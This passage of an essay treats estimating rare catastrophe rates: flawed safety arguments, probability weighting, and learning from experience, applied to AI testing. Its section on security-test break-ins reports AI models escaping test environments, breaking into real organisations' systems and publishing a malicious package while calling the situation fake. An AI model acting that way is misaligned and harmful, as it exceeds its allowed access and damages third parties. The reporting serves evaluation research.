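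NASA's managers did not get 1 in 100,000 from a count of flights, and nobody could have. Very small declared rates nearly always rest on an argument, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The declared probability is P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The decision-maker needs P(*X*), which is

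P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report declares a risk of one in a billion. The decision-maker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million, which brings the total to about a thousand times the declared figure. If the report had declared one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

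Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful arguments are flawed. One analysis suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. In the *Castle Bravo* nuclear test of 1954, American physicists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The prediction was too low because they had left the reactions of one form of lithium out of their model.

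Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some physicists had asked whether a collider might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the declared risk.

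A related argument was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent shows that, on the most cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival rules out only high rates. If the collider were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The collider's original safety assessors had called a 1 in 10,000 risk of destroying the Earth "a comfortable margin of error".

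The collider had been running for five years when two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed another gap in the safety argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the published conclusion held despite the flaw. A decision-maker who finds a flaw in an argument for safety is left with whatever they would have believed without the argument, because the flaw is not itself evidence of danger.

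Ord and colleagues accept that, for moderate probabilities, a mistake could just as easily make the true risk lower than the declared one as higher. When the declared risk is one in a billion, however, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion, but it can be far higher. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post that makes the same case, adds an exception. Someone who holds one of a billion lottery tickets has a one in a billion chance of winning, and doubts about how the lottery works shouldn't raise that estimate, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other. The upward correction for possible mistakes applies when an argument gives a probability far below what we would otherwise believe.

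Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also consider the chance that their own argument is wrong. Even if that chance were 90%, the remaining 10% chance that it is right would raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

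The most serious difficulty is estimating P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is for the colliders. In their example, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million would bring the total down from one in a million to two in a billion. The formula is useful for showing that a declared rate is too low to believe, but calculating a better one requires defending a value for this term. A second, independent argument for safety helps more than refining the first, since both would have to fail. The safety report on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva used three such arguments about black holes.

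The same calculation applies to the running example. Suppose a developer argues that its system causes a catastrophe once in ten trillion uses, and a reviewer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed. If it is, the reviewer thinks the rate could be one in a million, and at that rate 10,000 trials would almost always be free of catastrophes. Allowing for the possible flaw, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million uses is about 0.06%, some 6,000 times what the developer's rate implies. One of OpenAI's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21 because of a flaw in the method. Twenty forecasts by one team are a small sample, but they give no reason to think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is pessimistic.

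### Counting break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In each case, the model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

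The headline of Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) does not give the number of runs, so a reader who saw only the headline could not tell how common such break-ins are. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. The six runs are not independent, because four of them were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same company.

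Before the review, no break-ins were known. Applying the rule of three to 141,006 apparently clean runs would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 47,000, half the rate that the review found. The arithmetic would have been correct, but nobody had looked properly for failures. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, including training and tests unrelated to security, and found no further cases as serious.

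The total of seven leaves out an incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that resembled the incidents and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. The table shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a trial.

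| Trials | Runs with a break-in or other severe harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 150 runs of the simulated exercise, Claude Mythos 5 | about 123 | 82% |

The lowest rate is nearly meaningless as a measure of the models' behaviour, because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. The highest describes a situation designed to provoke harm. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs respectively. Anthropic warns against reading any of these as rates for real use, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

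To forecast break-ins in deployment, an evaluator would have to multiply the break-in rate in such situations by how often those situations arise, which Anthropic doesn't know. Its pre-release tests didn't reveal misbehaviour this severe because none of them combined an impossible security exercise with mixed signs of whether the environment was real.

The incidents also complicate the usual worry about evaluation awareness, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a malicious software package on the real internet, where 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic later showed it the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the transcript, it classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems, but during the incident it had clearly said this in only about 1% of its steps. A model that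 excuses harm because it believes nothing is real may do more damage in a test than in ordinary use, or it may excuse harm in deployment for the same reason. We can't tell which from the number of break-ins.

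## What is probability weighting, and can a finite record explain it?

A decision-maker who has seen declared rates be this far off may want to treat a small rate as if it were larger. People do this in laboratory gambles, even when the experimenter has told them the odds. Expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed *prospect theory*, which instead multiplies the value by a *decision weight*, the probability that a person appears to use, judging by their choices. People tend to give small probabilities weights above the stated number, and moderate and large ones weights below it.

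In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured these weights in 25 graduate students. A computer offered each student a gamble, such as a 1% chance of winning $200, alongside a series of sure amounts. The gamble's cash value was the sure amount at which the student's preference switched. The median student valued this gamble at $10, although it pays only $2 on average. The median student would also accept a sure loss of up to $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, which costs $4 on average. A 99% chance of winning $200 was worth $188, which is $10 less than its average payoff. The gambles were hypothetical, and the researchers paid every student a flat $25.

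When the chance of a gain was 10% or less, the students valued the gamble above its average payoff in 78% of cases. When the chance of a loss was that small, in 80% of cases they would pay more than the average loss to avoid the gamble, so the same people were inclined to buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

### The weighting curve

Tversky and Kahneman summarised the weights with a formula:

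*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ / [*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ]¹ᐟᵞ

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability, and lower values of γ bend the curve more. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a stated 1% chance of a gain, *p*ᵞ is 0.060 and (1 − *p*)ᵞ is 0.994. Their sum is 1.054, which becomes 1.090 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives a weight of about 5.5%. A 1% chance of a loss has a weight of 4.0%, and a 99% chance of a gain has a weight of 91%.

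A graph of weight against probability is shaped like an inverse S. For gains, it lies above the diagonal up to a probability of about 34% and below it after that, and it is steepest at the two ends. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters more the closer it is to impossibility or certainty. Going from 0 to 10% affects people's choices more than going from 30% to 40%. Kahneman later called the two ends of the curve the possibility effect and the certainty effect, according to Collins's online introduction to behavioural economics.

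In the 1979 version of the theory, an outcome's weight depended only on its own probability. The theory could therefore predict that people would choose an option plainly worse than another. The 1992 version avoids this by making the weight also depend on how the outcome ranks among the others, an idea the economist John Quiggin had published ten years earlier. The extra weight then goes to the extreme outcomes. With the median γ for losses, a 1% chance of the worst possible loss has a weight of 4.0%, while a 1% chance of a middling loss, with a 50% chance of something worse, has a weight of only about 0.6%.

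The lowest probability in the experiment was 1%, far above the failure rates that matter most in AI testing. Tversky and Kahneman considered the formula a reasonable approximation between 5% and 95%, and wrote that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". Psychologists also disagree about what the curve means. Nilsson and Juslin, in *Replications will not help*, praise a replication of the 1979 study but reject its conclusion that prospect theory is a good explanation of how individuals behave.

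### Expecting a wider range of outcomes

Kahneman and Tversky saw probability weighting as a departure from rational choice. Peters and colleagues instead trace it to a difference in expectations between the decision-maker and the observer who states a probability, such as an experimenter. If the decision-maker expects a wider range of outcomes than the observer does, the weighting curve takes an inverse-S shape even though neither has distorted a probability.

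Suppose the decision-maker and the observer both expect a change in wealth to follow a normal distribution with the same mean, but the decision-maker's standard deviation is twice the observer's. The observer thinks there is a 2.3% chance of a result at least two standard deviations below the mean. The same result is only one standard deviation below the mean for the decision-maker, who gives it a 15.9% chance. For a result at least three of the observer's standard deviations below the mean, the observer's chance is 0.13% and the decision-maker's is 6.7%. The two agree about the median, and above it the decision-maker's cumulative probabilities are lower than the observer's. Plotting the decision-maker's cumulative probabilities against the observer's produces the inverse S.

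A participant in an experiment might expect a wider range because they doubt the experimenter's honesty or their own grasp of the rules. Peters, in *Probability weighting and Ergodicity Economics*, borrows Nassim Taleb's term "ludic fallacy" for the assumption that people will take the odds in a game-like experiment at face value. Kahneman and Tversky made that assumption. They knew that people often overestimate the chance of rare events, which would affect choices in the same way. But because their participants had been told the odds, they concluded that something other than a wrong estimate must be affecting the choices.

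### From counts to weights

Outside the laboratory nobody announces the odds, and a decision-maker has to count. Peters gives the example of an event that occurred in 68 of 680 observations, or 10%. If events are independent, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the count is 68 give or take about 8. An observer would probably use 10%. Peters and colleagues suggest that a cautious decision-maker adds one standard error to the estimate for every outcome and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

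weight = (estimate + standard error) / (sum of the same for all outcomes)

In the example, adding the square root of each count raises the 68 occurrences of the event to 76.2 and the 612 non-occurrences to 636.7. The total is about 713, so the weight on the event is 76.2/713, or 10.7%.

This procedure increases the weight of rare outcomes because their estimates have larger relative errors, and the rescaling reduces the weight of common outcomes by the same total amount. The effect shrinks as the record grows. For an event seen 680 times in 6,800 observations, a frequency of 10%, the weight would be 10.2%.

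For a continuous quantity such as wealth, Peters and colleagues divide the possible values into narrow ranges and apply the same rule to each. In one of their illustrations, with a normal distribution and a short record, the lowest 1% of outcomes gets a weight of about 2.7%. The effect is larger for distributions in which extreme outcomes are more common.

### How well the model fits

Peters and colleagues fitted their curves to data from the 1992 experiment and from a 1995 study by Tversky and Craig Fox. One curve assumes the decision-maker expects a normal distribution with a different mean and a larger standard deviation. Another assumes a *t*-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but gives extreme outcomes a much higher probability. For comparison, they fitted the 1992 formula and a rival formula with two adjustable parameters. They found the four curves practically impossible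 to tell apart within the margin of error.

The curves are very different outside the range of the data. The table extends each curve to a probability of one in a million, using the parameters fitted to the 1992 experiment.

| Fitted curve | 1% treated as | One in a million treated as |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 formula | 5.8% | 0.025% |
| Two-parameter formula | 4.5% | 0.022% |
| Wider normal distribution | 4.5% | 0.067% |
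| *t*-distribution | 8.9% | 4.2% |

The highest weight in the last column is about 190 times the lowest, so a decision-maker's estimate of how much weight people give to a one-in-a-million catastrophe depends heavily on the choice of curve.

The fits also don't test the counting rule, because none of the four curves uses it. Peters and colleagues fitted the wider distributions directly, letting the mean and the width or shape vary. If the outcomes follow a symmetric distribution, the counting rule produces a curve that crosses the diagonal at 50%. The fitted normal curve crosses it at about 26%, so something other than counting would have to explain the difference. Peters and colleagues suspect the low crossing point is an artefact of the 1992 formula, but it also appears in their own fit.

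Other mechanisms can produce a similar shape. For example, *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) starts from the principle that the brain more accurately encodes what it expects to encounter more often.

### One failure in 100 runs, and none

If an evaluator sees one failure in 100 runs, the observed failure rate is 1%. Under the counting rule, the one failure becomes 1 + √1, or 2, and the 99 successes become 99 + √99, or about 109. The weight on failure is then 2/111, or 1.8%. Using the standard error of a proportion instead of the square root of each count gives 1.96%. Both weights are about twice the observed rate.

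If none of the 100 runs fails, the estimate and its standard error are both zero. The rule then gives 0 + √0 = 0 failures, so the weight on failure is 0%. Adding two or ten standard errors would not change this, and the weight would be the same after ten clean runs or ten million.

This is a serious weakness for safety testing, where the worst kinds of failure usually have not been observed. The rule is meant for people who want to avoid surprises, but a decision-maker who followed it would treat a catastrophe, or any other event they hadn't seen, as impossible until it first happened.

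Peters and colleagues' illustrations obscure the problem. The first applies the rule to the true distribution, in which every outcome has some probability. In the running example, if the true rate of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected number in 10,000 trials is 0.01. Adding its square root, 0.1, appears to multiply the true rate by about 11. But an evaluator sees a whole number of catastrophes. About 99 evaluators in 100 would see none and give catastrophe no weight. The remaining one would usually see a single catastrophe and give catastrophe a weight about 200 times its true rate.

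In the second illustration, a simulated decision-maker sees 100 random outcomes and sorts them into ranges. Peters and colleagues ran 1,000 of these simulations and used the variation between their estimates to get the standard error for each range. If a range has a true probability of 0.1%, about 90% of the simulated decision-makers see no outcomes in it, but the estimates vary across runs with a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points. The simulation adds this error to every estimate, including estimates of zero, so decision-makers who saw no outcomes in the range give it a weight of about 0.3% before rescaling, three times its true probability.

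A real decision-maker has only one record, so they can't measure how much results would vary across 1,000 records. They could estimate that variation from tests of comparable systems, or by assuming that outcomes follow a distribution of a certain shape. Both methods add information that the record lacks, as a prior does.

### Repairing the rule

Several methods already used for records with no failures give an unseen failure some weight. One of them, Wilson's method, stays close to the original idea of a single standard error, but calculates that error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. The estimate is the rate that is exactly one of its own standard errors above the observed rate. After *n* runs with no failures, that rate is 1/(*n* + 1). The table compares the methods.

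| Method | No failures in 100 runs | One failure in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | 1.0% |
| Adding one standard error and rescaling | 0% | 1.8% |
| Wilson's method with one standard error | 0.99% | 2.6% |
| Expected rate, uniform prior | 0.98% | 2.0% |
| Expected rate, Jeffreys prior | 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 95% upper confidence bound | 3.0% | 4.7% |

The last four methods all give a positive number after a record with no failures, and that number falls as the record grows. The expected rates are forecasts, while Wilson's method and the upper confidence bound give limits that are designed to err on the high side. After one failure, the counting rule happens to give nearly the same number as the expected rate under a uniform prior, which makes it look like a reasonable forecast. But unlike that expected rate, the counting rule doesn't work when there are no failures.

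### Why one standard error?

Peters and colleagues don't derive the size of the correction. A decision-maker following the same reasoning could add two standard errors instead of one, which would raise the weight after one failure in 100 runs from 1.8% to 2.5%.

The rule predicts the direction of probability weighting, but adding one standard error is also too little to explain its size in the experiments unless people behave as if their records were tiny. To turn 1% into the 5.5% that the 1992 formula gives for gains, someone with 100 observations would have to add more than 11 standard errors. They would have to add about five to reach the 4.0% it gives for losses. If they added only one, their record would have to contain about four observations to match the figure for losses, and less than one to match the figure for gains.

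The participants in those experiments also had no record of past outcomes to count, since the computer displayed the odds. They may have been in the habit of not taking stated odds at face value, because such odds are often wrong in daily life. Psychologists have run a more direct test many times by letting people learn the odds from experience.

### A dislike of surprises

The true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate. Peters and colleagues add the error instead of subtracting it because they assume the decision-maker "does not like surprises" and wants a reasonable worst case. Such a person prefers overestimating the rate to underestimating it, and no record of failures can show whether someone has that preference or ought to have it.

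Caution also explains only half of the pattern. Someone preparing for the worst would assume that a possible loss is more likely than it looks and a possible prize less likely, but Tversky and Kahneman's students overweighted small chances of both. Peters summarizes the rule with surfers' advice, "if in doubt, don't go out", which is hard to reconcile with paying $10 for a gamble worth $2. The inverse S could still come from people who expect a wider range of outcomes in both directions, but they would need a reason other than caution to expect it. Averaging over uncertainty about the true distribution can justify the wider range, although that is a different calculation from adding a standard error.

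Peters presents the model as a replacement for psychological explanations, which he thinks economists turn to too soon. But the model still relies on the psychological assumption that people dislike surprises. Ford and Kay argue more broadly in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology.

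Mixing estimates with preferences causes a practical problem when one person tests a system and another decides whether to deploy it. If an evaluator sees one failure in 100 runs and adds a standard error for caution, the declared rate is 1.8%. A decision-maker who doesn't know this and applies the same rule will use 2.8%. Readers can't tell from either number how much comes from the record and how much from caution. If the evaluator instead reports one failure in 100 runs, the decision-maker can choose how cautious to be.

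### Criticism of ergodicity economics

The counting model belongs to a research programme called *ergodicity economics*, which studies what happens to one person over time instead of the average over many possible outcomes. Critics have concentrated on the programme's broader claims, especially that people should maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) also disputes this claim. The counting rule doesn't depend on those broader claims, because it requires only a finite record and a dislike of surprises.

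One of the broader criticisms does bear on it. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that economists already have theories of choice when the probabilities are unknown. People would generally rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions, a pattern called *ambiguity aversion*. In an experiment that Peters had cited in support of his programme, participants were more cautious when gambles multiplied their money than when gambles added to it or subtracted from it. Doctor and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity aversion, arguing that the multiplied outcomes were harder to judge.

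Ambiguity aversion and probability weighting are easy to confuse. Experiments on weighting usually tell people the odds, as with the first urn, whereas someone relying on a finite record is closer to facing the second. In effect, Peters and colleagues attribute people's behaviour when told the odds to caution that would make more sense if the odds were unknown.

Quiggin was more sympathetic in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility* (2020). He saw the programme's focus on extreme, unlikely outcomes as one of many independent rediscoveries of his approach, though he added that he had not followed all the details. The counting rule gives extra weight to any rare outcome, whereas Quiggin's approach can reserve it for the best and worst. The two agree when the rarest outcomes are also the most extreme, as in a normal distribution. Testing an AI system may turn up rare but trivial failures,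 and the counting rule would give these extra weight too.

### Who is right?

Peters and colleagues' main reply to the charge of irrationality is that an inverse S shows a difference between two models of the world and "says nothing about who is right and who is wrong". They use a case from 2020 to show that the observer can be the one who is mistaken. In February the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that public concern about a coronavirus outbreak in the United States came from a bias in how people treat small probabilities, and a month later the country had a major outbreak.

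It does show that, but one case chosen after the outcome was known can't show how often the worried public is right. A fair count would also include the outbreaks that people feared but that never came. Peters and colleagues conclude that people who overweight rare events are making "wise decisions given the information available to them", but their own reply doesn't support this. If the curve doesn't show who is right, it can't be evidence of wisdom or of error.

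In a laboratory the question usually has an answer, because the experimenter set the odds. A participant may be sensible to doubt them, but is still wrong about that gamble. With the coronavirus, neither side knew the true probability. An evaluator who states a failure rate for an AI system is in a similar position to Sunstein, so a decision-maker who uses a higher rate isn't necessarily making a mistake. But they need a reason based on the record or on what is known about similar systems, and the counting rule can't provide one after a clean record.

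## Do people who learn from experience give rare events extra weight?

Tversky and Kahneman's students could read the odds of each gamble, but an evaluator testing an AI system has to learn the odds from the test results. Psychologists call choices with stated odds *decisions from description* and choices based on observed outcomes *decisions from experience*. People treat rare events quite differently in these two kinds of decision.

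In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested this on 100 students in Haifa, using six choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. Clicking was free, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. The table gives the results for four of the six choices. In each group, 25 students faced each of these four.

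| First option | Second option | Took the first option after reading the odds | Took it after drawing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |

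Hertwig and colleagues counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, so the rare outcome in the last row is winning nothing. In every row, the students who drew outcomes chose as if they gave the rare one less weight than the students who read the odds did. The percentage of students choosing a given option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 points over all six choices.

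### What small samples leave out

The median student stopped after 15 draws, or about seven from each gamble. Of the 25 students offered a gamble with a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 never saw the prize. Seven draws without a prize are weak evidence that the gamble has none, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the prize's probability is still 35%.

If an event has a 1% chance of occurring on each draw, the chance of missing it in *n* draws is 0.99ⁿ. The table shows how often people would see such an event in samples of three sizes.

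| Draws | Never see it | See it less than 1% of the time | See it more than 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 300 | 5% | 42% | 35% |

If the event appears even once in a person's 20 draws, its frequency in that sample is at least five times its true rate. These large overestimates balance the many samples in which the event never appears, so the average frequency across people is correct even though most people never see the event. The rare event came up less often than expected in 78% of the students' samples.

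The students' choices reflected how often they had seen the rare outcome. Of the 19 students who saw the 32-point prize less often than expected, one took the gamble, compared with four of the other six. When the rare outcome was a loss of 32 points, all 12 students who saw it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

It is debatable whether this counts as underweighting. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, separate three possible errors: a sample can differ from the true odds, a person can misjudge how often an outcome occurred in the sample, or they can give the judged probability too much or too little weight. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely followed the sampled frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect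 theory was wrong about 60% of the choices when applied to the true odds, but right about 63% when applied to the students' own estimates. Fox and Hadar conclude that sampling error explains almost the whole gap, and that people overweight small probabilities in both situations.

The 63% is weaker support for overweighting than it sounds, because choosing at random would produce 50%. Almost any theory also predicts that a student who has drawn only zeros from one button and only threes from the other will choose the threes, so that choice doesn't show how much weight the student would give to a rare prize they had seen.

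### When the sample matches the true odds

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The description-experience gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on how they measured it, much smaller than in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and about 7.5 when they chose between two gambles. The median sample was 20 draws, and in 36% of cases people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues identify small samples as the largest cause of the gap.

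Small samples only partly explain the gap. Wulff and colleagues picked out the cases in which the frequency a person saw was within a tenth of the true probability. The gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough of these cases to analyse. Other researchers had reduced sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws, and still found gaps of 3.5 to 26.1 points.

One possible reason is that people respond more to what they saw last, and a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Wulff and colleagues found this effect only when people decided when to stop drawing, so it may come from their reasons for stopping, such as having just seen a striking outcome, rather than from forgetting the earlier draws.

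The evidence is mixed on whether people underweight rare outcomes they have seen. Of 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 found underweighting and 17 found overweighting, though in three of the 17 the overweighting was weaker than when people were told the odds. One found neither, and two were inconclusive. In their own data, people seemed to weight observed frequencies about correctly when one option was a sure amount, and to overweight rare outcomes when both options were gambles. They advise caution about this result.

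### Does the gap contradict the finite-record explanation?

The students who drew outcomes, unlike those who read the odds, could have applied Peters and colleagues' counting rule, which adds a margin for error to each count. The results seem to contradict the rule. If caution about a short record causes overweighting, people with short records should overweight rare events more than people who know the odds. For example, someone who sees one prize in ten draws has much more reason to doubt their estimate than someone who reads "10%", and under the counting rule should treat the probability as about 14%. But the experiments found that people who read the odds gave rare events more weight than people who drew outcomes, even when the draws happened to match the true odds.

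The counting rule's main weakness, that it gives no weight to unseen outcomes, is also why it describes the students fairly well. Suppose everyone follows the rule after 20 draws from a gamble with a 1% prize. The 82% who never see the prize give it no weight, while those who see it once give it a weight of 7.9%. The average weight is about 1.5%, which is above the true probability. But most people choose as if the prize didn't exist, so an experimenter who counted their choices would report underweighting.

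The finite-record explanation could therefore still describe how people treat events they have seen, but the gap limits it. To also explain the weighting curve for stated odds, Peters and colleagues would have to assume that people trust those odds less than a handful of their own draws.

### Rival explanations of the weighting curve

Fennell and Baddeley (2012), in *Uncertainty plus prior equals rational bias*, assume that people combine a stated probability with a prior. The resulting estimate lies between the two, so low probabilities move up and high ones move down. For example, someone who starts with a uniform prior and trusts a stated 1% as much as one occurrence in 100 observations would estimate 2/102, or about 2%. If they trusted it as much as 100 occurrences in 10,000 observations, they would estimate 1.01%, so on this account the bias shrinks as the evidence grows.

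The same calculation gives an 11% probability to a prize that hasn't appeared in seven draws, but most students chose as if there were no prize, perhaps because the buttons were unlabelled and nobody had told them what they could win. Wulff and colleagues describe an experiment by Abdellaoui and others in which people sampled and then saw a list of all the possible outcomes, including any they had not drawn. They overweighted rare outcomes, though less than people who read the odds.

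Other researchers think the noise is in how the brain represents a probability, even one that a person has just read. Frydman and Jin tested whether people are most precise about the probabilities they expect to meet most often, which are usually those near 0 and 1. They showed 800 people pairs of fractions, always the same distance apart, and asked which was larger. People were most accurate below 0.2 and above 0.8. In a second experiment, people valued gambles with a $25 prize. When the chance of winning was middling, each extra percentage point added $0.26 to the valuations of people who had got used to middling probabilities and $0.17 to those of people who had got used to extreme ones. A fixed weighting curve can't explain that difference.

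Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation*, also found that precision was greatest near 0 and 1, both when people chose between gambles and when they estimated the share of coloured dots in a picture. When the mix of proportions in the pictures changed, people's expectations adapted but the pattern of precision stayed the same. This is evidence against Frydman and Jin's view that precision is closely tied to expectations, although precision may just adapt more slowly.

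In both models, a longer test record would not remove the bias. Even if an evaluator ran a hundred times as many trials and reported 1% with far more confidence, a reader would still misperceive the number. Reducing the noise in the reader's perception would reduce the bias. In Tong and colleagues' formula, halving that noise cuts the bias to about a quarter of its size, except for probabilities close to 0 and 1.

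In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu assume that people judge an option by imagining only a few of its outcomes, because thinking takes time. Someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster. It is more efficient to imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants and then correct for this, as evaluators do with importance sampling. The correction is incomplete when people imagine only a few outcomes, so extreme outcomes get too much weight. This bias shrinks as people imagine more outcomes, but collecting more data does not directly affect it.

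This model predicts that people overweight outcomes because they are extreme, not because they are rare. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than equally common moderate ones, and overestimated how often the extreme ones had happened. *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) also shows that paying extra attention to unlikely outcomes can be the best use of limited attention. In its model, plentiful information removes the bias only if people distinguish between the outcomes that matter. For example, a traveller who treats all baggage damage as the same will overestimate the average damage if an insurer's advertisement focuses on total losses, however much the traveller thinks about it.

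Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, suspects that much of the pattern has little to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the average of all the boxes, in this example a certain $2.50. People overvalued sets with few winning boxes and undervalued sets with many, about as strongly for mirrors as for lotteries. If they were simply struggling with the calculation, more data would help only by making the options easier to compare.

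A re-analysis of Oprea's data, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attributes the result to the 75% of participants who made mistakes on comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly but still showed probability weighting in the lotteries. Even in this group, people who made larger errors in valuing the mirrors tended to show stronger weighting, so difficulty may still explain part of the pattern.

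Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and we can't tell which ones do from the weighting curve alone. In *Attribute attention and option attention in risky choice*, Zilker and Pachur (2023) found that similar curves can come from very different habits of attention, such as looking too little at the probabilities or more at one option than the other.

### Evaluators who have seen only clean runs

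Any lesson for AI evaluators is an inference from laboratory gambles with small stakes, where the rare outcomes were far more common than the failures that matter most in AI testing. If evaluators behave like the students, someone who has watched 10,000 clean runs will tend to act as if a catastrophe can't happen. Evaluators are even less likely to encounter a one-in-a-million catastrophe in testing than the students were to encounter a rare prize. On average, 10,000 runs would include 0.01 catastrophes, while seven draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize would include 0.7 prizes.

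A decision-maker who reads the upper confidence bound in a report may give the same catastrophe more weight than the evaluator who ran the tests, even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that doctors and parents disagree about a childhood vaccine for a similar reason. Both can look up that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination, but the doctor has also seen many vaccinated children, and probably none who had a seizure.

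Unlike the students, evaluators usually know which failures they are looking for. Abdellaoui's experiment suggests that people take unseen outcomes more seriously when they have a list of them, so listing the possible failures next to a clean test record may help. Such a list would not help with kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

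## Does uncertainty about the rate make catastrophe more probable?

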